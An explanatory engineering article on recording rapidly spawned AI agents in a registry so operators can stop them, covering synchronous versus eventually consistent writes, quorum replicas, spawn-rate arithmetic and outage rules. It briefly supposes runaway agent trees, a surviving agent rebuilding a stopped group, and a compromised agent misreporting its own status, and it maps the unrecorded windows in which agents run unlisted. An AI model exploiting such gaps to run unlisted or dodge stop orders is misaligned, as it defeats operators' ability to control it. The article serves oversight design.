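# Synchronous and eventually consistent registration of rapidly spawned AI agents

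## What a registry of running agents records, and when

A registry of running AI agents stores one record for each agent, so that a person or a program can find those agents and stop them. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as reading files, running code, or sending requests to other services. Agents can also start other agents, either directly or through an orchestrating program that hands out the work, and each such start is called a *spawn*. A parent can split a job into ten parts and have ten children working on them almost at once, and unless a limit prevents it, the children can do the same. The set of running agents can then change faster than any person could track, so a program has to keep the list. Its designer has to decide whether an agent must wait for its record or may begin without one.

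Under *synchronous registration*, an agent starts only after its record has committed. A record has committed once it will survive the failures that the registry's designers planned for, such as the loss of one disk or one machine. Engineers call the write a *blocking write* because the agent's start waits for it. Under *asynchronous registration*, the agent starts first and the record follows. In both cases, an agent starts when its model first receives its task. Before then, a container may be loading libraries, but nothing in it is choosing actions yet.

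Whoever controls a model can cut off inference (the running of the model to produce output), and every agent that depends on it then halts at its next step, listed or not. But this also halts unrelated work. A runaway research job and a hospital's booking system may use the same model, and an operator who wants to end only the research job must know which agents belong to it. A *stop order*, an instruction to end a defined set of agents and let no more of that set start, works only as well as the list it relies on. Gaps in this list do more harm than gaps in most inventories because a missed agent can spawn others, so even if an operator stops 99 agents out of 100, the last one may rebuild the group.

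A company can truthfully confirm that it has stopped a group of agents only if it knows which agents were in the group. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies with the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down and, after a government order, to confirm that they had done so. Two congressmen introduced the bill in July, and it was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert tells IT staff to inventory all their agents and divide them into smaller groups that existing cloud controls can manage. This is sound advice for long-running agents, but an inventory taken days ago won't include an agent that started four seconds ago and will finish within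 a minute.

### Three things that go by the name of registry

Cloud companies now sell products called agent registries, which differ from the list of running agents needed in an emergency, though a buyer could easily confuse the two. AWS Agent Registry, from Amazon's cloud division, is a catalogue of agent types. When the preview came out in April 2026, Techzine listed poor visibility into which agents are running first among the problems it was meant to address. Techzine also reported that the product stores metadata on who published an agent, which protocols it uses and how to invoke it. AWS (2026) describes a workflow in which administrators can approve records before they become discoverable, and InfoQ (2026) reported an early user's finding that any update returned a record to draft status to await approval again. That rule is reasonable for a catalogue, since a changed description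 deserves a second look, but it would be unworkable for the record of a run, which changes by the second.

The actual running of agents falls to a separate service, AgentCore Runtime, in the documentation from AWS. Invocation counts and uptime figures were a later addition that AWS's *The future of managing agents at scale* promised, so that customers could see "what's actively working in production" beside what merely exists. (The preview is over: Atlan's *What is AWS Agent Registry?*, a page by a vendor of data catalogues, dates general availability to 31 August 2026.)

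The equivalent product from Google Cloud catalogues agents, tools, endpoints and skills. Some Google services automatically add the agents that a customer deploys on them, but only within one project. Google Cloud's *Register agents* explains that for agents anywhere else, somebody has to enter the endpoint address and configuration by hand. A component named Agent Gateway queries the catalogue before routing live requests between agents and tools, so an operator could plausibly use the catalogue to cut off a whole type of agent. However, each entry describes a deployed component with an address, so a thousand simultaneous runs behind that address would share one entry.

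Academic work on agent registries has mostly looked at catalogues as well. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five of them on security, authentication, scalability and maintainability, but not on how soon a new agent appears in the list. One of the five is the MCP Registry, a public index of servers that offer tools to agents. Client applications fetch its data at intervals and serve users from their own copies. These copies may be slightly out of date, which doesn't matter to someone choosing a tool.

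Self-reporting schemes come closer to providing the information needed to stop agents. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposed one in October. It is at version 0.1, and no standards body has endorsed it. Each agent sends short messages to a status server. The first registers the agent and declares how often, from every 1 to every 300 seconds, it will send a *heartbeat*, a message that shows it is still running. The server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence, so an agent with a ten-second heartbeat can have stopped up to 25 seconds before the list shows it.

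An agent must register before it sends any other event, and a server that receives an event from an unregistered agent returns an error. This rule governs the order of messages, not when the agent may start work, so it does not make registration synchronous. Gosmar and colleagues expect agents to register when they begin to operate, but do not require them to wait for the server's answer before making their first tool call. They also let agents store events during a brief outage and deliver them in a batch later, which makes sense only if the agents keep working in the meantime. The server answers a registration with HTTP code 202, which means that it has accepted the request, not that it has finished processing it.

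An agent that never registers has declared no heartbeat, so its silence triggers no response. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that the orchestrator or hosting platform report on behalf of agents that exist only for a single invocation, using the identifier of a "logical" agent that several instances may share. A dashboard could then show a hundred instances as one line. The scheme is better at other tasks, such as distinguishing a slow agent from a stuck one or letting an operator's verdict override what a compromised agent reports about itself.

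The component that starts short-lived agents has the best view of them. A *control plane* is the part of a computing platform that records, schedules and stops work, as distinct from the machines that do the work. From here on, *run registry* means the control plane's own record of the agents now running. The idea is older than language models. Gosmar and colleagues trace it to a 2004 specification by FIPA, a standards body for software agents, in which every agent platform had a management system that kept a directory of its agents and their states. Kubernetes, a widely used control plane for containers, works in a related way. It records each request to run a container in a replicated database before a machine picks up the request and starts the container.

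A container is not an agent, though. An orchestrating program may run fifty agents as fifty loops inside one container, and Kubernetes then has a single record for the lot. A run registry therefore needs its entries from whichever component hands each model its task. That component is also the only one that can hold the task back, which is why the choice between synchronous and asynchronous registration is mainly a choice about the control plane. A team writes its catalogue entry when it publishes an agent, perhaps weeks before any given run, and a self-report comes from a program that is already up. (A team could wrap an agent in code that sends an ASP registration and withholds the task until the server has replied. The wrapper would then be doing the control plane's job.)

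### An invented example

The worked numbers from here on come from an invented example, which describes no real operator's system. A root agent spawns 10 children. Each child spawns 10 of its own, and so on to four levels, which makes

10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 descendants.

All the agents start within 10 seconds, at an assumed even rate of 1,111 a second. In a real tree, more of the starts would come towards the end, because nine in ten agents are on the bottom level. Each agent runs for 60 seconds and makes one tool call a second. A write to the registry takes 10 milliseconds.

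The last agents start at second 10 and the first ones finish at second 60. For the 50 seconds in between, all 11,110 agents are running at once and together make 11,110 tool calls a second. Over their full runs, they make 666,600 calls. The spawn rate is an assumption.

### Write then start, or start then write

For a single child in the example, the two orders look like this:

```
WRITE, THEN START (synchronous)

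   0 ms   parent asks for a child
          control plane sends the child's record to the registry
  10 ms   record commits
          control plane hands the child its task
          (the child has a record from its first moment)

START, THEN WRITE (asynchronous)

   0 ms   parent asks for a child
          control plane hands the child its task and queues the record
  10 ms   record commits, at the earliest
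  later   record appears in the list that a stopper reads
          (until then the child runs unlisted)
```

The *unrecorded window* is the time from an agent's start until it appears in the list that a person or program reads to find agents to stop. With asynchronous registration, a window of ten milliseconds is close to the best case. Many systems queue records and send them in batches, so the window lasts as long as the queue takes to drain.

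The control plane can write an agent's record before or after starting the agent, and in either case it can crash between the two steps. If it writes the record first and crashes before starting the agent, the registry lists an agent that doesn't exist. Someone working through the list during an emergency will send that agent a stop order and get no reply. This is a nuisance, especially under pressure, because an agent that is running but unreachable doesn't reply either. But the record has an identifier and usually points to a machine that someone can check, and if they find no agent there, they can delete the record.

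If the steps are reversed, the crash leaves an agent with no record. If the record was still queued in the crashed program's memory, it is lost, and the control plane restarts with no trace of the child. The unrecorded window then lasts for the rest of the agent's life, which in the example is a minute and about 60 tool calls. To find the agent, someone has to search the machines directly or notice what it is doing.

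So one order can make the list too long and the other can make it too short. Let A be the set of agents now running and R the set of agents with a committed record. Write-then-start keeps A ⊆ R at every moment, whereas start-then-write lets A contain members that R lacks. (The inclusion can also fail at the other end of an agent's life. The control plane must delete a record only after it has confirmed that the agent has ended, and a cleanup job that deletes entries too eagerly will produce unlisted agents however carefully the starts went.)

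Lost replies cause the same two kinds of leftover even when nothing crashes. If the registry commits a record but the acknowledgement is lost, the control plane cannot tell whether the write arrived. Retrying with a new identifier gives one agent two records, and giving up leaves a record with no agent. The usual remedy is to choose the identifier before the first attempt and reuse it, so that a repeated write changes nothing. The reply to a start instruction can also be lost, and the control plane then does not know whether the child is running. A well-designed registry therefore marks a record as "starting" first and "running" later, and any process that stops agents has to treat both states as alive.

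For someone who must halt agents, a registry that lists too many is better than one that lists too few. But synchronous registration makes every start slower and dependent on the registry, so somebody has to decide in advance what happens to new agents when the registry is down.

### Three replicas

A registry on one machine fails when that machine fails, so operators keep several copies, or *replicas*, on separate machines. A *quorum write* commits once a majority of the replicas have stored it. With three replicas, that means two, so the registry can lose any one machine and still hold every committed record. The write also does not have to wait for the slowest replica. If the three reply after 4, 10 and 40 milliseconds, the record commits at 10 milliseconds.

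Reads need a majority of replicas too. Any two pairs of replicas out of three share at least one member (2 + 2 > 3), so a stopper who asks two replicas and combines their lists will see every committed record. Asking one replica is not enough. Suppose a child's record has committed on A and B but has not yet reached C. The control plane correctly lets the child start, but a stopper who reads only C, perhaps because it is nearest, gets a list without the child, even though the write was synchronous. An operator who asks a vendor only about writes therefore won't learn whether a stopper's list can omit a running agent.

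*Linearizability*, which Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing defined in 1990, rules this out. In a linearizable registry, every read reflects all writes completed before it began, as if there were a single copy. Overlapping majorities alone do not guarantee this. If a write has reached only replica A, one reader can ask A and B and see the record, and a later reader can ask B and C and not see it. With a single copy, the record could not appear and then vanish. There are two common ways to prevent this. A reader that finds a record on too few replicas can copy it to a majority before returning an answer, or all requests can go through one replica, the leader, which first confirms with a majority that it is still the leader.

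This gap is fairly harmless for someone trying to stop agents, because under synchronous registration a record that comes and goes in this way belongs to an agent that has not started yet. However, the agent may well start just after the read, and even an up-to-date list doesn't help with that, so a stop order needs a way to catch starts in progress.

An *eventually consistent* registry guarantees much less. Its replicas may disagree for a time, but they agree once writes stop and messages arrive. Typically the nearest replica stores the record, replies at once and sends copies to the others in the background. The copies often arrive quickly, but the definition puts no limit on the delay. It requires agreement only after writes stop, and in the example 1,111 writes arrive each second while the tree is growing, which may be when someone wants to read the list. Lag also tends to grow with load.

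Worse, if the nearest replica fails before it copies the record to the others, the record is permanently lost. A registry that must survive the loss of one machine therefore can't treat a reply from one replica as a commit. A control plane that waits for that reply gets the delay of a blocking write without its protection.

The order of the two steps and the consistency of the list are separate choices, then, and either can leave an agent out:

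| | The stopper's read is linearizable | The stopper reads a replica that lags |
|---|---|---|
| Write, then start | The list has every agent that started before the read and is still running | The list lacks agents whose records have not reached that replica |
| Start, then write | The list lacks agents whose records have not committed | The list lacks agents whose records have not committed or have not reached that replica |

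### Partitions and latency

Once the network between the replicas fails, no design can both keep lists linearizable and answer every request. Eric Brewer conjectured this in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Engineers call this the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Consistency here means linearizability, and availability means that every request to a replica that has not failed gets a response. A *partition* is a fault in which all messages between one group of replicas and another are lost.

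Suppose a partition separates A and B from C, and a control plane on the side of A and B registers a new agent. Availability requires the write to complete, even though no message about it can reach C. After the write completes, a stopper on C's side requests the list from C, and availability requires C to respond. C has received exactly the messages it would have received if nobody had registered the agent, so it must return the same list as in that case, without the agent. Since the read began after the write completed, the read is not linearizable. A registry that can be partitioned must therefore either let some requests fail or return lists that can be out of date.

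In a quorum registry, the partition disrupts the minority side. A and B still form a majority, so a control plane that can reach them registers agents as before. One that can reach only C cannot get a second copy stored, so it must either start no agents or start them without committed records. A stopper on C's side must likewise choose between no list and an old one. The theorem's "availability" is stricter than the everyday meaning. During a partition, a quorum registry counts as unavailable even if most of its clients notice nothing, because C is refusing requests even though it has not failed.

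Gilbert and Lynch also drew a corollary that is more relevant to normal operation. When messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, a replica cannot tell a lost message from a slow one, so a registry that must always respond cannot guarantee linearizable answers even in runs where no messages are lost.

In *Consistency Tradeoffs in Modern Distributed Database System Design* (2012), Daniel Abadi extended CAP to cover normal operation as well as failures. Under his formula, PACELC, if there is a partition (P), a system trades availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), it trades latency (L) against consistency (C). The second trade arises because a system with several replicas must either wait for some of the others before it replies or reply without them, and waiting slows every write, even when nothing has failed. Abadi held that this trade had shaped several well-known databases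 more directly than the first.

Registration designs fall into the same categories. A control plane that blocks on a quorum write, and starts nothing when it cannot get one, is PC/EC in Abadi's notation, because it gives up availability in a partition and speed the rest of the time. In the example, that adds 10 milliseconds to each of 11,110 starts. A control plane that starts agents at once and sends their records to the nearest replica is PA/EL. It adds no wait to any start, but it leaves some agents unlisted even in normal operation. An operator can also block in normal operation and let agents start unrecorded while the registry is unreachable, which is PA/EC. The weakness of this compromise is that the registry may be unreachable when the operator wants to stop the agents, since a fault large enough to cut off the registry, or an agent that has caused one, is also a likely reason to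 stop them.

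## Measuring the spawn rate and the delay a blocking write adds

The delay a blocking write adds depends on how many agents start in the busiest second and how long a write takes under that load. A registry's load depends mostly on how many agents are starting, but this number is hard to look up because companies that publish figures about their agents usually report how many are running.

### Agents running at once and agents started per second

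Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a count of running agents in September 2026. In August, the company's main internal platform had about 30,000 agents busy with research and engineering at any given moment, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, converts a count like this into a start rate:

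agents running at once = starts per second × mean lifetime in seconds

The law holds for long-run averages, provided the number of running agents isn't steadily growing or shrinking. So 30,000 running agents could mean very different loads on a registry:

| Mean lifetime | Starts per second needed to keep 30,000 running |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 500 |
| 10 minutes | 50 |
| 45 minutes | 11 |
| 8 hours | 1 |

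Neither Soni nor Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, which covers the same announcement, gives a mean lifetime. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a repost of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked for over 45 minutes before stopping in its longest sessions, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. But these are extreme cases from a different group of agents. The internal agents could run for much less time on average, or for much longer if many run overnight. The 30,000 figure is therefore compatible with one start a second and with several hundred.

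Mint also reports that a monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. That is about 373 a second, or one every 80 seconds for each of the 30,000 agents. If a decision is roughly one tool call, the agents in the invented example, which each make one call a second, call tools far more often than Anthropic's.

Little's law gives only an average, and agents tend to start in bursts. Suppose the invented tree of 11,110 agents runs once an hour, with all the starts in a ten-second burst. The average rate is 3 starts a second over the hour, 185 over the busiest minute, and 1,111 over the burst. The rate may also vary within the burst. If each of the four levels took a quarter of the ten seconds, the 10,000 agents on the bottom level would start within 2.5 seconds, at 4,000 a second. An operator who sized the registry from the hourly average would underestimate the peak rate by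 a factor of more than a thousand.

The component that hands each model its task is the place to measure the peak spawn rate. It can log each agent's start time, its parent's identifier, its depth in the tree and, later, its end time. An operator can use these logs to count starts in one-second windows and find the highest count, the deepest tree, the most children under one parent and the spread of lifetimes. The logs need to cover the largest jobs, which may run only once a month. They should also include failed and retried starts, since each can require a write.

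Short agent lifetimes add more writes. A registry that marks a record as "starting", then as "running", and finally deletes it handles three writes per agent. Only the first has to block the start, but all three use capacity. In the example, deletions begin at second 60 and come at 1,111 a second, the same rate as the starts.

### Limits that current products document

Agent products cap some of these numbers. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a script in Claude Code can run up to 16 agents at once by default and 1,000 per run. Users can set the limit on simultaneous agents from 1 to 256. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the company's programming agent, Codex, defaults to a maximum of six open agent threads and a nesting depth of 1, which lets the main session spawn children but stops those children from spawning more.

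At these settings, a single user puts little load on a registry. Sixteen agents that each live for a minute need about one new start every four seconds to replace them. But the limit applies to each run, so it doesn't cap the total for a company. A thousand developers with a full run each would have 16,000 agents running and start 267 a second. If a scheduled job launched all the runs at the same time, the first second could bring thousands of starts.

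A limit on the number of children per parent is weaker still, because it multiplies with depth. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, allows five levels of nesting and five active children per agent by default, as OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains. Five children at each of five levels comes to

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 descendants

under one root, if no other limit intervenes. Claude Code has allowed five levels of nesting too since June 2026, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a page by an independent vendor of add-ons.

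The invented tree is meant to strain a registry, so it is larger than any of these defaults would permit. It has eleven times as many agents as one Claude Code workflow may start, and it is four levels deep, while Codex allows only one level by default. Still, an operator can't treat the defaults as a safe upper bound, because users can raise many of them and some features bypass them. In Claude Code's "ultracode" mode, in which the model plans a workflow for every substantial task, the program doesn't apply its usual limit on concurrent subagents to those that Claude spawns directly.

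### What a start already costs

Ten milliseconds may be a lot or a little, depending on what else has to happen before an agent does anything useful.

If each agent gets its own virtual machine, it has to wait for that machine to boot. Firecracker, an open-source program from AWS that several sandbox services use to run small virtual machines, can boot one in about 125 milliseconds and create up to 150 a second on one host, according to its developers. At that rate, the hypothetical burst would need eight hosts just to boot the machines. If the agents are loops inside a program that is already running, nothing has to boot, and the registry write may be the longest step before the model receives its task.

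The model then has to respond, which can take much longer than either step. The newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* lists 108 seconds to the first token (the first word or piece of a word) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two large models from Anthropic. A 10-millisecond write adds about 0.01% to that. Small models can respond much faster, and the same write adds about 3% to a 300-millisecond wait.

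Some operators already delay agents for other reasons, by far more than a registry write would. When a Claude Code script starts several matching agents together, the program holds back all but the first until the first agent's response begins, so that the rest can reuse the part of the prompt that the model has already processed. By default, the hold can last up to five seconds, which is 500 times as long as the example's registry write. Anthropic's internal platform also has an online monitor that checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, as Mint reports. A registry write happens once per agent and does not have to judge whether an action is safe, so an operator who accepts such a monitor has little reason to object to the latency of registration.

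### The parts of a quorum write

Most Kubernetes clusters keep their records in etcd, an open-source replicated database. Suppose a run registry uses etcd with three replicas, one of which is the leader. A write then goes through these steps:

1. The control plane sends the agent's record to the leader.
2. The leader appends the record to its own log on disk and, at the same time, sends it to the two followers.
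3. Each follower appends the record to its log, waits for its disk to confirm that the data is in permanent storage (a *flush*), and replies.
4. Once two of the three replicas have flushed the record, it has committed, and the leader tells the control plane.

After the record reaches the leader, the shortest possible wait is roughly one network round trip to the faster follower plus one flush. The etcd project's documentation gives planning figures for both. A round trip takes up to several hundred microseconds within a data centre, about 50 milliseconds within the United States and as much as 400 milliseconds between continents. A flush takes about 10 milliseconds on a spinning disk and often less than one on a solid-state drive. With solid-state drives, this comes to:

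| Where the replicas are | Round trip | Flush | Shortest wait for a commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | under 1 ms | under 1 ms | under 2 ms |
| Across the United States | about 50 ms | under 1 ms | about 50 ms |
| Different continents | up to 400 ms | under 1 ms | up to 400 ms |

Within one data centre, the disk matters as much as the network, and an operator can shorten the wait by buying faster drives. Across regions, distance accounts for nearly all of the wait. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each 100 kilometres between two replicas adds at least a millisecond to the round trip. New York and London are about 5,600 kilometres apart, so a round trip between them takes at least 56 milliseconds, a minimum that changes to etcd cannot reduce.

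Because a commit waits only for the faster follower, an operator could put two replicas in one region and the third on another continent and still have fast commits. But losing the first region would then remove two of the three replicas, and the registry would stop accepting writes. The control plane's distance from the leader also adds delay. A write from a control plane in Frankfurt to a leader in Virginia includes an Atlantic round trip even if the followers are right next to the leader.

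Queueing accounts for the rest of the delay. The etcd project's 2017 benchmark of version 3.2 shows how much it can add. The test wrote 256-byte records to three cloud machines with solid-state drives. A single client that waited for each write before sending the next completed 583 writes a second, at an average of 1.6 milliseconds each. A thousand clients writing to the leader at once completed about 44,000 a second, but each write took 22 milliseconds. Throughput rose 76-fold while each write took about 14 times as long, because the database commits waiting records in batches.

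So a registry's latency is a poor guide to its throughput. The single client was slow because it never had more than one write in progress, although the database could have handled many more. Today's machines should beat the 2017 figures, but an agent's record may be larger than 256 bytes and may pass through other software on its way to the database, so an operator has to measure the actual registry. To help find the cause of a slow write, etcd exports the duration of its log flushes as `etcd_disk_wal_fsync_duration_seconds` and the round-trip time between replicas as `etcd_network_peer_round_trip_time_seconds`. The agent waits from when the control plane sends the record until the control plane receives the reply, so the control plane should also time that interval during the busiest hour.

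### A thousand recorded starts a second

Google has run a control plane at close to the example's rate. *How Google Does It* (Massri and Różacki, 2025) describes a test of a Kubernetes cluster with 130,000 nodes, the machines that run containers. Kubernetes starts containers in units called *pods*, and the cluster created up to 1,000 pods a second while assigning pods to nodes at the same rate. Kubernetes records each pod before any node starts it, so this amounts to synchronous registration at that rate.

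The average rates were below the peak. In the first phase the cluster took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to scale to 130,000 pods, an average of 591 a second, and a later batch of 65,000 pods averaged about 750 a second. For inference services that had to start quickly, 99% of pods started within about 10 seconds. Massri and Różacki don't break down that time, but a single 10-millisecond write would be only a thousandth of it, so such a write is unlikely to explain the slowest starts.

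Keeping track of the nodes took far more writes than starting the pods did. Each node renews a *lease*, a record that lapses unless the node keeps updating it, so that the control plane can detect when a node has failed. The 130,000 nodes needed 13,000 lease updates a second, or one per node every ten seconds. A run registry has the same problem if every agent renews its own record. In the example, 11,110 agents with a ten-second heartbeat would send 1,111 updates a second for as long as they all ran, as heavy a load as the burst of starts. An operator who plans capacity only for starts would run out towards the end of the burst, when new agents are still arriving and thousands of existing ones are renewing their records.

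Google ran the test on its own product in an experimental mode, at twice the number of nodes it officially supports. The records went into a proprietary store based on Spanner, Google's distributed database. A year earlier, Bradstock and Różacki (2024) had announced in *65,000 nodes and counting* that Google's Kubernetes service was moving from etcd to this store to support larger clusters. The result therefore shows that a control plane can record a thousand starts a second, but not that an ordinary etcd cluster could do it with 13,000 lease updates on top.

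*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a high rate of more than 19,000 registrations a second for a prototype registry built specifically for agents. The prototype gives agents verifiable identities, so that an agent at one company can find one at another and check who runs it. Registration took 58 milliseconds on average, 127 at the 95th percentile and 153 at the 99th.

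These latencies cover much more than a database write. To register an agent, the prototype checks that the applicant controls an internet domain, issues certificates, and adds the event to a log that outsiders can audit. Publishing the agent's address records, which Zhang and colleagues timed separately, took only 9 milliseconds on average and 11 at the 99th percentile. The operator of a run registry can do the identity checks once, when a team publishes the agent, and have each run's record point to the result instead of repeating the checks at every start.

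These figures may not reflect the delay a blocking write adds, for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues put each component of the prototype on its own server and mention no replicas of the registry's data, so the 58 milliseconds probably don't include waiting for a majority of replicas. Also, 19,000 requests a second is surprisingly high for a procedure that includes domain checks and certificates, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain whether the throughput test repeated every check for every request.

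### How 10 milliseconds becomes 111 seconds

In the invented example, each write takes 10 milliseconds, but the delay to the tree depends on which writes have to wait for others.

If every parent sends the records of its ten children at the same time, the writes overlap, so each level of the tree adds 10 milliseconds. An agent on the fourth level therefore starts 40 milliseconds later than it would without registration.

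Now suppose each parent registers one child, waits for the reply, and then registers the next. The tenth child waits 100 milliseconds, and a bottom-level agent descended through the tenth child at each of the four levels waits 400. The average bottom-level agent waits 220, because the average child is 5.5th in line at each level. A programmer can cause this accidentally by putting a blocking call inside a loop.

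The worst arrangement is one queue for the whole tree, which happens if every write goes through a single connection or lock that admits one at a time. Then the 11,110 writes take

11,110 × 10 ms = 111 seconds.

The first agents finish their 60 seconds of work long before the last ones start, so the full tree never runs at once.

The registry's latency is the same in all three cases. If the registry handles one write at a time, it completes 100 writes a second. To keep up with 1,111 starts a second, it must have about 11 writes in progress at any moment, by Little's law applied to writes instead of agents (1,111 writes per second × 0.01 seconds per write ≈ 11 writes).

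Distance between replicas adds more delay when writes have to wait for one another. If the replicas were spread across the United States and each write took 50 milliseconds, the parallel version would add 200 milliseconds, the one-child-at-a-time version up to 2 seconds, and the single queue would take over nine minutes.

### Waiting for the slowest sibling

An average of 10 milliseconds says nothing about the slow writes, and parents are more exposed to those than children are. Each child waits only for its own write. But a parent that needs the results of all ten children is delayed if any one of them starts late. If 1 write in 100 is slower than the 99th percentile, the chance that a parent meets at least one such write among ten is

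1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

With a hundred children, an agent's chance of encountering a slow write would be 63%. The invented tree has 1,111 agents with children, including the root, so about 106 of them would encounter a slow write. The root depends on all 11,110 writes, and some of those are practically certain to be slow.

This calculation assumes that slow writes occur independently, but they often don't. A disk that stalls for 200 milliseconds delays every write that arrives in that time. Slow writes then cluster, so fewer parents are affected, but those that are may have all their children delayed. If siblings' writes are always slow together, the chance that a parent is affected falls back to 1%.

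How much these delays matter depends on how long the slow writes take. In the prototype by Zhang and colleagues, the 99th percentile was 2.6 times the mean. At the same ratio, the example's slow writes would take 26 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. A leader crash is more serious because it can stall every start for a second or more. By default, etcd's followers wait at least a second without receiving a message from the leader before they begin an election. Operators should therefore check the longest waits in their logs as well as the percentiles.

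### Close to the registry's capacity

Suppose instead that the registry can't keep up because it can commit only 500 writes a second. During the ten-second burst, 11,110 records arrive and 5,000 commit, which leaves 6,110 in the queue. These take another 12 seconds to commit, so the last agent to register waits about 12 seconds. The average wait over the burst is about 6 seconds. These waits would be about the same even if each write still took only 10 milliseconds once it reached the front of the queue.

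(In a real tree the delay would partly limit itself. An agent that hasn't started can't ask for children, so a slow registry slows the arrival of new requests. But the registry still has to commit 11,110 records, and at 500 a second that takes 22 seconds, however the requests are spaced.)

Delay also grows before the registry reaches its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from a record's arrival to its commit is

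T = 1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the capacity in writes per second and λ is the arrival rate. The time depends on the spare capacity. If an operator has 900 writes a second to spare and loses half of that, the mean time goes up by about a millisecond. If the operator has 20 to spare and loses half, it goes up by 50.

The formula makes strong assumptions. Requests must arrive at random and independently of each other, at a constant average rate below the registry's capacity. The registry must handle them one at a time in order of arrival, service times must follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), and the queue must have had time to settle. The formula also leaves out fixed delays, such as the network round trip, which add to the total.

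Spawning breaks the assumption of independent arrivals, since a parent that creates ten children sends ten requests at once. If requests arrive in groups of ten, and the groups themselves arrive at random, the mean time becomes 5.5 / (μ − λ). The 5.5 is the average position in a group of ten. For the example's 1,111 starts a second:

| Capacity (writes per second) | Share in use | Mean time, single arrivals | Mean time, arrivals in tens |
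|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56% | 1.1 ms | 6.2 ms |
| 1,500 | 74% | 2.6 ms | 14 ms |
| 1,200 | 93% | 11 ms | 62 ms |
| 1,120 | 99% | 111 ms | 611 ms |

The delays in the last row are too high for the example, because a ten-second burst would end before the queue had fully built up. The other rows are more realistic, but etcd also departs from the model by batching writes, and a registry that commits many records together handles groups of requests better. An operator can use the formula to estimate where delays become a problem, but needs a load test that sends requests in groups, as agents would, to measure the registry's actual delay curve.

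### Latency or throughput

For most agents, a blocking write adds too little latency to determine the choice between synchronous and eventually consistent registration. When a model decides to spawn children, it must first produce some output, so each level of the tree takes at least one model response before the registry write. If a response takes two seconds, four levels take 8 seconds, and parallel registration adds 40 milliseconds, or 0.5%. This assumes a single-region registry with spare capacity and replicas that are close together.

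The case for a blocking write is weaker when a script does the spawning. A script can create a whole level of agents at once without waiting for a model, and if the agents are short loops on a small, fast model, a cross-region write of 50 milliseconds or more could be a noticeable part of their run. The operator can make writes fast again by keeping a separate registry in each region, but anyone who wants to stop the agents must then query every registry to get a full list.

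Throughput is the harder limit, because it depends on the largest burst that anyone on the platform might cause. The operator needs enough capacity for the peak start rate and for the status changes, deletions and heartbeats that fall in the same seconds, plus some spare to keep the queue short. If the registry can't supply this, a faster disk or a closer replica may not help much. The operator can instead divide the records among several registries, cap the spawn rate, or write fewer records.

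One advantage of a slow registry is that it limits how fast a runaway tree can grow. At 500 writes a second, the hypothetical tree takes 22 seconds to grow instead of 10, which gives a person or a monitoring program a little longer to notice. But an unrelated job that asks for a single agent at the end of the burst also has to wait 12 seconds, behind thousands of queued registrations. Separate queues or rate limits for each tree would slow the runaway job without delaying other jobs.

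A long queue can also have the same effect as an outage. Control planes usually give up on a write after a fixed time. If that limit is 5 seconds, about 59% of the requests in the example with 500 writes a second would time out, because every request made after the first 4.1 seconds would wait longer than 5 seconds. If the control plane then retries, it adds more requests to the queue, unless the registry can recognise and drop the duplicates. When a reply doesn't arrive, the control plane can't distinguish an overloaded registry from a dead one, so it will apply its outage rule to those agents even though the registry is still running.

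## Deciding what happens to new agents when the registry is unreachable

If the registry doesn't confirm an agent's record in time, the control plane can either refuse to start the agent (*failing closed*) or let it run without a committed record (*failing open*). *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two doors. A bank vault stays locked when its badge reader can't reach the access database, but a building's exit door opens without a badge during a power failure. The operator of a run registry has to choose in advance because the control plane must apply the rule as soon as an outage begins.

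### The registry's share of the downtime

A blocking write makes every start depend on the registry. If one system can't work without another and the two fail independently, their availabilities multiply, as AWS's *Availability* explains. Suppose the platform that runs the agents is available 99.95% of the time and the registry 99.9%:

0.9995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9985

Agents can then start 99.85% of the time. In a 30-day month, the platform is down for about 22 minutes, and the registry is down for about another 43 while the platform is up. Together, these outages block starts for about 65 minutes, roughly three times as long as platform outages alone would.

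Google's rule of thumb is that a critical dependency should have one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it, or about a tenth of the downtime. This platform would therefore need a registry with 99.995% availability, or about 2 minutes of downtime a month. If a dependency falls short, Treynor and colleagues advise compensating for it, and they list failing open as one way to do so.

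All four levels of the invented tree need the registry, but a single outage blocks every level, so the registry's downtime counts only once. The same is true of any dependency that several levels share.

The length of each outage matters as much as the total downtime. An availability of 99.9% allows 43 one-minute outages a month, which agents could handle by retrying, or one outage of nearly nine hours a year, which would stop a day's work.

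### Replicas that fail together

The multiplication assumes independent failures. For a platform and its registry, this assumption makes the estimate only slightly too low. If every platform outage fell within a registry outage, agents could start 99.9% of the time instead of 99.85%. The assumption is much more misleading when an operator uses it to estimate how much replicas help.

With three replicas that are each available 99.9% of the time, a quorum registry stops accepting writes when at least two are down. If they fail independently, the probability of this is

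3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

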